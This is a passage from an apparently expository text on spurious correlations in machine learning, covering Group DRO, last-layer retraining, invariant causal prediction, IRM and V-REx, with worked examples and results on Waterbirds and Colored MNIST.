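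As training continues, the growing loss on the minority counteracts the majority's pull, and $w_s$ levels off at $\frac{1}{2}\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 1.1$. The shape weight $w_c$ keeps growing, but only logarithmically, because the gradients shrink as the model fits the examples better. By our calculation, $w_s$ falls to 10% of $w_c$ after about 100,000 units of training time $t$, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each step). At a learning rate of 0.001, this means 100 million steps. Reaching 5% takes about 60,000 times as long. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's relative contribution generally shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

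To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing copy. Duplication adds no new points, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

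In the example above, importance weights that give the majority and the minority equal total weight would remove the background's early advantage in training. They would not remove a geometric skew, because they do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

### Simple features and large networks

The spurious feature is often simpler than the core feature, though neither skew requires this. Neural networks tend to learn simpler features first, which is known as simplicity bias. In one artificial test, each input contains two strings of bits, and the label depends on the parity of the longer string, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of ones. The shorter string's parity matches the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples, and it is easier to learn because it depends on fewer bits.

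A feature learned early can hold back the learning of others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example that the network already classifies correctly with probability 0.99 produces an error signal one fiftieth as strong as an example at 0.5. Once the network can classify most photographs by their background, those photographs do little to make it learn shape. The signal to learn shape then has to come from the minority of photographs whose background is misleading, and a large network can memorize a small minority instead of learning shape.

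*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) provides a clear case of such memorization. Delzer and Bender trained an 18-layer ResNet on 800 artificial images in which the label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness also agrees with the label 98% of the time. Each of the two minority groups had only eight training images. The network classified all 16 correctly, but its accuracy on new images from the worse of the two groups was 1.8%.

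In 2020 Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed, by experiment and by theory, that overparameterization (having more parameters than are needed to fit the training data) can increase reliance on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that this effect depends heavily on how the network is trained. They trained networks at different learning rates on digits whose color predicted the label, then measured accuracy on test data without that correlation.

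| Network | Lowest accuracy over the learning rates tried | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |

The larger networks had the lowest minimums but also much higher maximums than the fully connected network. Size made the outcome more variable rather than simply worse, although these networks also differ in architecture.

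### How a large learning rate helps

Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates generally made networks more robust to spurious correlations, up to the point where training became unstable. In their explanation, the network follows the spurious feature early in training, so it gets the majority right and the minority wrong. A large learning rate makes the network's raw outputs grow quickly, so its wrong predictions become very confident. As the outputs grow, the cross-entropy loss keeps rising on confidently wrong examples and falls exponentially on confidently right ones.

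If 95 majority examples have a margin of 1 and 5 minority examples have a margin of −1, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$ on each majority example and $\ln(1 + e) \approx 1.31$ on each minority example, so the minority contributes 18% of the total. If the outputs become five times as large, the losses are about 0.007 and 5.007, and the minority contributes 98%. The effect is similar to reweighting the data in favor of the minority, but nobody has to identify the minority examples.

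Across the experiments, accuracy on data without the spurious correlation rose with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it. The benefit of tuning the learning rate also varied widely. For a ResNet-50 shown two digits side by side, where the brighter digit was the spurious feature, accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% depending on the learning rate. For a pretrained transformer on photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%. Other settings matter too. On the colored digits, tuning the batch size, the momentum or an L2 penalty brought the best accuracy to about 90%, close to the 92% achieved by tuning the learning rate.

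### Underspecification

Most of the networks in these learning-rate experiments reached 100% training accuracy, but their accuracy differed greatly on data without the spurious correlation. This is an example of underspecification, in which several predictors fit the available data equally well and details such as the learning rate or the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

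Ordinary test data may not reveal the difference either. In the two-feature example with equally clear shapes, classifiers with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.2)$ are both right on every combination of animal and background, because the background can lower the second classifier's margin by only 0.2. Testing them on more photographs from the same camera would therefore not separate them by accuracy. But if a new camera makes the background signal six times as strong, a cow on sand has a margin of $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ under the second classifier, which misclassifies it, while the first still gets it right.

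Ordinary test data can also hide a failure because the cases that would reveal it are rare. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images have different color casts. Color and diagnosis were strongly correlated in both the training and validation images, and the classifier was right on 99.0% of the validation images. On new images, its accuracy was 9.2% for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis.

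### Groups and Waterbirds

Such failures become visible when one measures accuracy separately for each group, meaning each combination of a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(f) = \min_{(a,y)} \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid a, y\big)$$

Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used in 2020, is a standard dataset for studying spurious correlations. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite images with water or land behind the bird. Background and label correlate in the training set but not in the test set. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training set has 4,795 images and its smallest group has 56. A classifier that got all 56 wrong and everything else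 right would have a training accuracy of 98.8%.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied to neural networks in the same work, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples and average loss $L_g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

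This is the OOD risk when $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all mixtures of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The objective therefore covers changes in how common each group is, but not changes within a group, such as a new kind of landbird.

Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, because the worst group can keep changing. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three operations:

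1. It computes the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. It multiplies each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

If four groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 2.0, one update with $\eta = 1$ changes the weights to about 0.08, 0.09, 0.32 and 0.52. The network then learns mostly from the two groups with the highest losses.

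This scheme can fail when a large network memorizes the smallest groups, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong regularization and early stopping. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the user sets. This term is $C/7.5$ for a group of 56 images and $C/60$ for a group of 3,600. It shifts weight toward small groups, on which networks usually generalize worse, without changing the gradient of each group's loss.

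### Methods without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and few datasets include these labels. Just Train Twice, a method that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, uses the errors of a first model instead. It trains a deliberately weak model, then trains the final model with extra weight on the training examples that the weak model misclassified.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show animals on unusual ground, and that the first model misclassifies 40 of these and 10 of the other 950. If each misclassified photograph gets a weight of 20 and the rest keep a weight of 1, the unusual photographs have a total weight of $40 \times 20 + 10 = 810$ and the others have $10 \times 20 + 940 = 1{,}140$. If every photograph has the same loss, the unusual photographs' share of the training loss rises from 5% to about 42%.

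The method works only if the first model's errors reveal the groups. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the fully trained network made no errors on the training set, so it could not have been used to identify any group. The first model must also rely on the spurious feature, and Barsbey and colleagues caution that this "default" behavior can change greatly with the learning rate.

Paired examples are another source of supervision. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same digit in two colors. During training, the method adds a correction that makes the network treat the two images more similarly. The pairs can be few, often under 3% of the training data, and the method can work even if the training set contains no minority examples. But someone still has to know which attribute is spurious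 and be able to change it.

### Retraining the last layer

The methods above assume that the network has to learn something different. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a much smaller change, called deep feature reweighting. As Delzer and Bender describe it, one first trains the network as usual on the biased data, then retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group, preferably images that the network has not seen.

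Suppose the representation contains one number for shape and one for background, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the original last layer gives them weights of 1 and 3. A cow on sand scores $1 - 3 = -2$ and is classified as a camel. In the balanced set the background no longer predicts the label, so retraining the last layer on that set reduces the background's weight. If the weights become 1 and 0, the same cow scores 1 and is classified as a cow, even though the representation has not changed.

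In the original experiments, a balanced set about a quarter the size of the training data was enough to match methods such as Group DRO. This suggests that ordinary training often learns the core feature, and that much of the failure comes from the weight the last layer gives to the spurious one. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite several other works, including one by Izmailov and colleagues from 2022, that also attribute most of the out-of-distribution error to the last layer.

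How well this works depends on the representation. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 512 examples to train linear classifiers to predict the label and the background of Waterbirds images from the features of two pretrained networks. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, accuracy was about 95% for the label and 65% for the background. With features from a ResNet-50, it was about 85% and 81%. The DINOv2 features therefore make the label easier to learn and the background harder. When the researchers added a strong background signal to the DINOv2 features, a transformer trained on them in the ordinary way again showed no robustness, even though the signal changed the features in only one direction and left the rest of the information about the bird in place.

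### When the minority is very small

Many evaluations of these methods use datasets with hundreds of minority examples. Delzer and Bender tested the methods with far fewer. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. In the versions shown here, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of these images, so each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, Follicles, contains microscope images of ovarian follicles with a naturally occurring correlation, and its smallest group had 93 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images, in percent.

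| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | No correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| CelebA Blond | Hair color | Gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer | Color cast of the hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
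| Follicles | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The last column refers to counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the true label has changed too. If not, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. It had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of the nine experiments. However, Bender is one of the method's developers, and the comparison favors it because its teacher was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, which the other methods did not have.

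The conditions were also unusually hard for the other two methods. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images that the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining had almost no effect. On Follicles, the network started at only 81.6% on the balanced set, and last-layer retraining gave the best result in the table. Group DRO also started from an already trained network. The results therefore show only how well these methods work when they are applied after training with very little data.

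Choosing among the corrected models was also hard. With two validation images per minority group, a model's measured accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on half of such images has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 such models would appear perfect. For one method on CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the correction acted on the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it acted on the sixth.

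Group labels are hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the network. This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images in one of the minority groups it identified had the right label for the watermark. On CelebA Blond, it produced nothing usable.

### Encoding, decoding and use

Last-layer retraining works because a network can encode a feature without using it to predict. We therefore distinguish three claims about a feature and a representation $\Phi(x)$.

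| Claim | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is encoded | $\Phi(x)$ carries some information about the feature | Any method that recovers the feature better than chance |
| The feature is decodable | A specified simple predictor can recover the feature from $\Phi(x)$ | The accuracy of a linear classifier on new examples |
| The output depends on the feature | Changing the feature, with all else equal, changes the output | Pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature |

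A feature can be encoded even if a given predictor cannot decode it. Suppose two units of the network each take the value 0 or 1, and the feature is present exactly when they differ. The two units determine the feature, but no linear classifier gets all four combinations right. Whether a feature can be decoded depends on the type of predictor and the amount of data, so the core feature may still be encoded when last-layer retraining fails. Delzer and Bender suspect that on Squares the relevant information was easier to separate in earlier layers, though the lack of fresh images could also explain why retraining failed.

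A feature can also be decodable without affecting the output, so the 81% accuracy in decoding the background from the ResNet-50 features does not show that a bird classifier built on them uses the background. But if a classifier computes its output from $\Phi(x)$ alone and that output changes with the background, then $\Phi(x)$ must change too, so it encodes the background.

Testing for dependence requires an intervention on the input or on the network. For paired inputs, Surner and colleagues define the disagreement rate as the fraction of pairs whose two members receive different predicted classes. If recoloring a digit changes the prediction in 30 of 100 pairs, the output depends on color. A rate of zero does not rule out dependence. The classifier with weights $(1, 0.2)$ never changes its answer when a clear animal moves from grass to sand, but its score falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and a strong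 enough background signal would change the predicted class. Comparing scores as well as predicted classes would detect the dependence without that stronger signal.

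## Invariant prediction and invariant risk minimization

Most of the corrections above require knowing the spurious feature, whether from group labels, paired images or a balanced dataset. Invariance methods instead use a record of which environment each training example came from. They look for a relation between inputs and target that stays the same across those environments, without anyone having to name the features that change.

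### Testing subsets of variables

The idea comes from causal inference. Suppose all the direct causes of a target $y$ are measured, and environments differ because of interventions, meaning outside changes to how some variables get their values. If no intervention acts on $y$ itself, the distribution of $y$ given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. The distribution of $y$ given only some of its causes, or given one of its effects, may change.

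Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this observation into a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). Its linear form assumes that some set of variables $S^*$ satisfies

$$y = \gamma^\top x_{S^*} + \varepsilon$$

with the same coefficients $\gamma$ and the same distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ in every environment, and with the noise independent of $x_{S^*}$. The method has three steps:

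1. For every subset of the variables, it tests whether a regression of $y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment.
2. It keeps the subsets that pass.
3. It outputs the variables that belong to all of the subsets it kept.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from experiments that switched off one gene at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset fails. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity did not differ significantly between the experiments and the observations, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes. If every other passing subset also contains YPL273W, the method reports that gene as a cause of YMR321C's activity.

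If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the output contains no false causes, meaning that every variable in it belongs to $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ itself passes its test with probability at least 95%, and when it does, the variables common to all passing subsets must be in $S^*$. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which variables the interventions affected.

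The method can also miss causes. With a single environment the empty subset passes, so the output is empty. With unlimited data, adding environments can increase the number of causes the method identifies and never reduces it. In linear Gaussian models, a separate intervention on each variable other than $y$ is enough to identify all the causes of $y$, provided that it changes that variable's mean or variance. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the output can easily be empty when there are too few interventions.

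Testing every subset is also slow, since 20 variables have about a million subsets and each further variable doubles the number. Peters and colleagues suggest assuming a limit on the number of causes, or first discarding variables that do not help to predict $y$ in the pooled data. Gu and colleagues proved that merely deciding whether a useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments. Unless P = NP, every method is therefore slow on some problems.

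For images, selecting a subset of the measured variables would not work even with unlimited computation. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) consider observations in which every measured variable mixes causes of $y$ with effects of $y$, so no subset contains information about the causes alone. A pixel is such a variable, because its value depends on the animal, the background and the lighting together. A method for images therefore has to construct the core feature from the pixels instead of selecting it from among them.

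### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a two-variable example to show how hard it is to find an invariant rule even without pixels. Their Example 1 has the same causal order as the earlier example with $\beta$, but here the amount of noise changes between environments:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

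The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The environments of interest also include those with other values of $\sigma^2$ within a finite range and those with any change to how $x_1$ or $x_2$ is generated.

Regressing $y$ on $x_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. Regressing it on both variables gives

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}\,x_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\,x_2$$

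so $x_2$ gets a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. The reason is that $x_2$ differs from $y$ only by noise of variance 1, while $x_1$ differs from it by noise of variance 10 or 20. When $\sigma^2$ is small, $x_1$ is the better guide. The weight on $x_2$ therefore depends on the environment, and only the regression on $x_1$ is both useful and invariant.

Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments averages the variances to 15 and gives $x_2$ a weight of 15/16. Worst-case training, as in Group DRO, raises that weight to 20/21. The error of any linear predictor in this example is at least as high at $\sigma^2 = 20$ as at $\sigma^2 = 10$, so the objective selects the best predictor for the noisier environment. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk, to allow for its noise, does not solve the problem either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove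 that, under mild conditions, the solution is still a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and here every such average puts a weight between 10/11 and 20/21 on $x_2$.

The cost appears outside the training range. The table gives our calculation of the mean squared error.

| Environment | Pooled training | Worst-case training | $x_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2 = 10$ (training) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 10 |
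| $\sigma^2 = 20$ (training) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 20 |
| $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| $\sigma^2 = 10$, noise in $x_2$ raised to variance 1,000 | 879 | 907 | 10 |

Feature matching rules out the core feature $x_1$, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that has the same distribution in both environments is the one that is always zero.

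ICP fails here too. It requires the errors of the correct regression to have the same distribution in every environment, but the errors from regressing on $x_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With enough data, ICP rejects every subset, including the correct one.

### One final layer for all environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a weaker kind of invariance. Its goal is a representation $\Phi$ for which the same final layer $w$ is optimal in every training environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best unrestricted final layer outputs the expected target given the features, so $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)]$ must be the same across environments wherever the features take the same value. In Example 1, the expected value of $y$ given $x_1$ is always $x_1$, however noisy $y$ is, so $\Phi(x) = x_1$ meets this requirement.

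*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the requirement as a conditional independence. With cross-entropy and an unrestricted final layer, IRM requires $y$ to be independent of the environment given $\Phi(x)$. If $\Phi(x)$ contains only the background of an animal photograph, the country still helps predict the label, because an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. Once the animal's shape is known, the country adds no information about the label.

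A constant representation, which ignores the input, can also be invariant. IRM therefore combines the requirement with low error:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

This is a two-level problem. The outer level chooses $\Phi$ and $w$ to predict well. The inner level has a separate minimization for each environment, and $w$ must solve all of them. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ exactly would mean training a final layer to completion in every environment, which is impractical inside a neural network's training loop.

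### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues make several simplifications to get a practical version, IRMv1. They first replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the prediction error.

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best final layer, but it can push gradient descent away from the right answer as it gets close. In Example 1, let the representation be $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that $c = 0$ removes the spurious feature. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best final layer gives the second feature a weight of $(10/11)/c$, which undoes the shrinking. At $c = 0.001$ this weight is about 909 and the penalty is about 826,000, yet at $c = 0$ the penalty is zero.

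A better penalty uses the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is optimal. For squared error, this penalty measures how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the least-squares solution. In the same example, the squared violation is $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. Both fall smoothly to zero as $c$ approaches 0.

Dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying $w$ by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the penalty much smaller. Fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$ prevents this. In principle this loses nothing, since any invertible change to the final layer can be made in $\Phi$ instead.

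The fixed layer can even be the single number 1, in which case $\Phi(x)$ is itself the prediction. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is enough. A weight vector $v$ comes from some representation with a shared optimal final layer exactly when $v \cdot \nabla R_e(v) = 0$ in every environment, which means that rescaling the prediction slightly would not reduce the risk in any of them. The result is IRMv1:

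$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

For the pooled predictor from Example 1, we calculate that the derivative with respect to $w$ is about 0.59 at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.59 at $\sigma^2 = 20$, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. Pooled training depends only on the sum of the two derivatives, which is zero. IRMv1 squares each one before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.69. The only linear predictors with zero penalty are $x_1$ with a weight of 1 and the predictor that is always zero. Of these, $x_1$ has the lower error.

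But the multiplier $\lambda$ must be large, because the invariant predictor has much more training error. Its two risks sum to 30, compared with about 1.9 for the pooled predictor, so its total including the penalty is lower only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. In sample code for a version of this example, Arjovsky and colleagues weight the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

Training estimates the gradients from small random batches of examples. Squaring one noisy estimate would inflate the penalty, since the square of the noise is never negative. The algorithm instead multiplies gradients from two separate batches of the same environment, so their independent errors average out.

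With these simplifications, the penalty is not convex even for linear models, so the result of training can depend on the starting weights. Because $w$ is a scalar, the penalty tests only whether the output has the right overall scale, a much weaker test than checking whether $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)]$ matches across environments at every value of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues later constructed nonlinear predictors that have a penalty near zero but still rely on spurious features.

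### Which environments, and how many

IRM checks invariance only across the training environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in a linear setting this can guarantee invariance across all environments of interest. They assume that $y$ is a fixed linear function of hidden core variables, plus independent noise with mean zero. The $d$ observed inputs are linear mixtures of these core variables and spurious ones, and the core variables must be recoverable from the inputs. The spurious variables may correlate with the noise in any way. The proof requires neither a causal graph nor Gaussian data.

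Suppose that $\Phi$ is a linear representation that keeps $r$ independent dimensions of a $d$-dimensional input. If the training environments are diverse enough, a final layer that is optimal for $\Phi$ in all of them is optimal in every other environment too. This theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments. A representation that discards more information needs more environments because it can more easily appear invariant by accident. With ten inputs, for example, a representation that keeps five dimensions needs at least eight environments, while one that keeps a single dimension needs at least 20.

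The proof makes "diverse enough" precise. If the learned predictor differs from the true rule, its error in each environment correlates with the inputs in some direction. The final layer can be optimal in that environment only if $\Phi$ discards that direction. But a representation that keeps $r$ of $d$ dimensions can discard only $d - r$. If the directions from all the environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions, a wrong predictor cannot be optimal in every environment. Given enough environments, this condition holds for almost every possible set of input covariances.

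Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they do not count as diverse. Splitting the data by a recorded variable creates differences, but may destroy the invariance. Peters and colleagues require that $y$ have no influence on the variable used for the split. A hospital could therefore split its scans by the machine that took them, but not by the treatment the patient received after diagnosis.

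The environments must also differ in the right respect. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a work on text classification, states that IRM succeeds only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relations do not. If 90% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, the background would pass the test as easily as the shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, therefore says the scientific question is whether the chosen environments make the invariant predictor identifiable.

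IRM may work with fewer environments than the theorem requires. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on larger versions of Example 1 with ten core and ten spurious variables, in some cases adding hidden common causes or scrambling the inputs. They used only three training environments, whereas the theorem would require more than 12. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight setups. ICP tended to reject most of the variables, including true causes.

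No comparable theorem about IRM exists for nonlinear models. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate one and could not. Lu and colleagues obtained a guarantee for a different method, which first recovers the hidden variables behind the observations and then identifies which of them cause the target. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about the distribution of those hidden variables given the target and the environment.

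### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM on images is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. Each image receives its label and color in three steps:

1. Digits 0–4 get a preliminary label of 0 and digits 5–9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. The final label reverses the preliminary one with probability 25%.
3. The color is red for a final label of 1 and green for a final label of 0, except that it disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

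The label noise is essential because it makes $p(y \mid x)$ differ between environments, as the blur did in the earlier animal photographs. Without it, the whole image would be an invariant representation, and IRM would not favor shape over color. The noise also limits shape to predicting the label 75% of the time, while color predicts it 85% of the time on average in training, so a model that minimizes the pooled error relies on color.

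Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse than random guessing in the test environment, where the color rule is right only 10% of the time. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is also higher than a classifier using both color and shape could achieve on new images, so the network must have memorized some of the noisy labels. IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a model without color information. It was not fully invariant, since the relation between output and label still differed between environments for the most confident predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because few examples fall in that range.

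IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower than ERM's. Again, whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the environments of interest. Gu and colleagues note that the background still helps prediction wherever more than half of the cows and camels appear against their usual background. They propose a linear method that penalizes variables whose use makes predictions differ between environments. The penalty is adjustable, and raising it gradually moves the solution from the pooled regression to the invariant one.

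Colored MNIST is also a favorable test for IRM. The spurious feature is a single color, its correlation with the label differs between the training environments by design, and nothing else changes. Even matching features across environments separately within each label could in principle solve it, because the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in every environment. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, now describes the evidence for its superiority over ERM as limited. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of the optimization and partly to the fact that each label provides only a few bits of information for learning an invariant mechanism.

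### Equalizing the risks

The main variant of IRM compares the risks themselves. A model that relies on color has an error of 20% in the first training environment and 10% in the second, while one that relies on shape has an error of 25% in both. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, penalizes such differences:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

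Here $\beta$ is the penalty strength and $m$ is the number of training environments. If risk is measured by error rate, the color rule has a total risk of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a total risk of 0.50 and a variance of zero. V-REx therefore selects the shape rule once $\beta$ exceeds 80. Worst-case training selects the color rule because its highest training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape rule.

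The word "extrapolation" refers to a related version of the method. Worst-case training covers mixtures of the training environments, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the extrapolating version also allows negative weights. On Colored MNIST, a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second gives a color disagreement of $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, the same as in the test environment. The color rule has an error of 90% there, while the shape rule still has 25%. Not every such combination is a real distribution, because negative weights can produce negative probabilities. Making the risks equal protects against all of these combinations, but may require a model to do worse in the easiest environment.

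In experiments with the original settings for IRM, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7% on Colored MNIST, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for worst-case training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that some of its Colored MNIST results came from settings tuned on the test environment. Those results show what the penalties can achieve with suitable settings, but not whether a user could find such settings from training data alone.

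IRM and V-REx differ more when the mix of inputs changes as well. In three variants of Colored MNIST, the researchers also varied how often the classes, particular digits or shades of each color appeared. They tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the strongest imbalances, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx did better than chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants. V-REx was more robust, though still very sensitive to its settings. It also outperformed IRM on simulated robot-control tasks.

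IRM does better than V-REx when the target is noisier in some environments than in others. In Example 1, predicting $y$ from its cause, $x_1$, gives risks of 10 and 20, while predicting it from its effect, $x_2$, gives a risk of 1 in both environments. V-REx penalizes differences in risk, so with a strong penalty it selects $x_2$ and discards $x_1$. The V-REx paper derives this failure mathematically and confirms it in simulations, where IRM did much better. If only the noise in $x_2$ varies, equal risks require a weight of zero on $x_2$, so V-REx correctly predicts $y$ from $x_1$ alone. The paper also proves that, in linear models with constant target noise, equal risks identify the causal predictor if the environments include three different interventions on every input.

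The effect of both penalties also depends on when they are increased. On Colored MNIST, the best results came from raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the training data. An early increase pushes the network toward a constant prediction before it has learned any useful features. A late increase has little effect because the network has already memorized its training data, so every training risk is close to zero. Group DRO can fail for the same reason. After enough training with ERM alone, both penalties were close to zero, but the network still relied on color.

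## Where invariance penalties fail

An invariance penalty has little effect on a network that has memorized its training data, but more data would fix that problem. To find failures that more data would not fix, Rosenfeld and colleagues studied which predictors IRM would select given unlimited examples from every training environment.

### Counting environments

Their model starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with the same probabilities in every environment. The label determines the averages of hidden core features $z_c$ and hidden spurious features $z_s$, and a function $f$ mixes both into the observation $x$:

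$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s)$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change with the environment $e$. Two different sets of features never produce the same observation, so the features are recoverable in principle.

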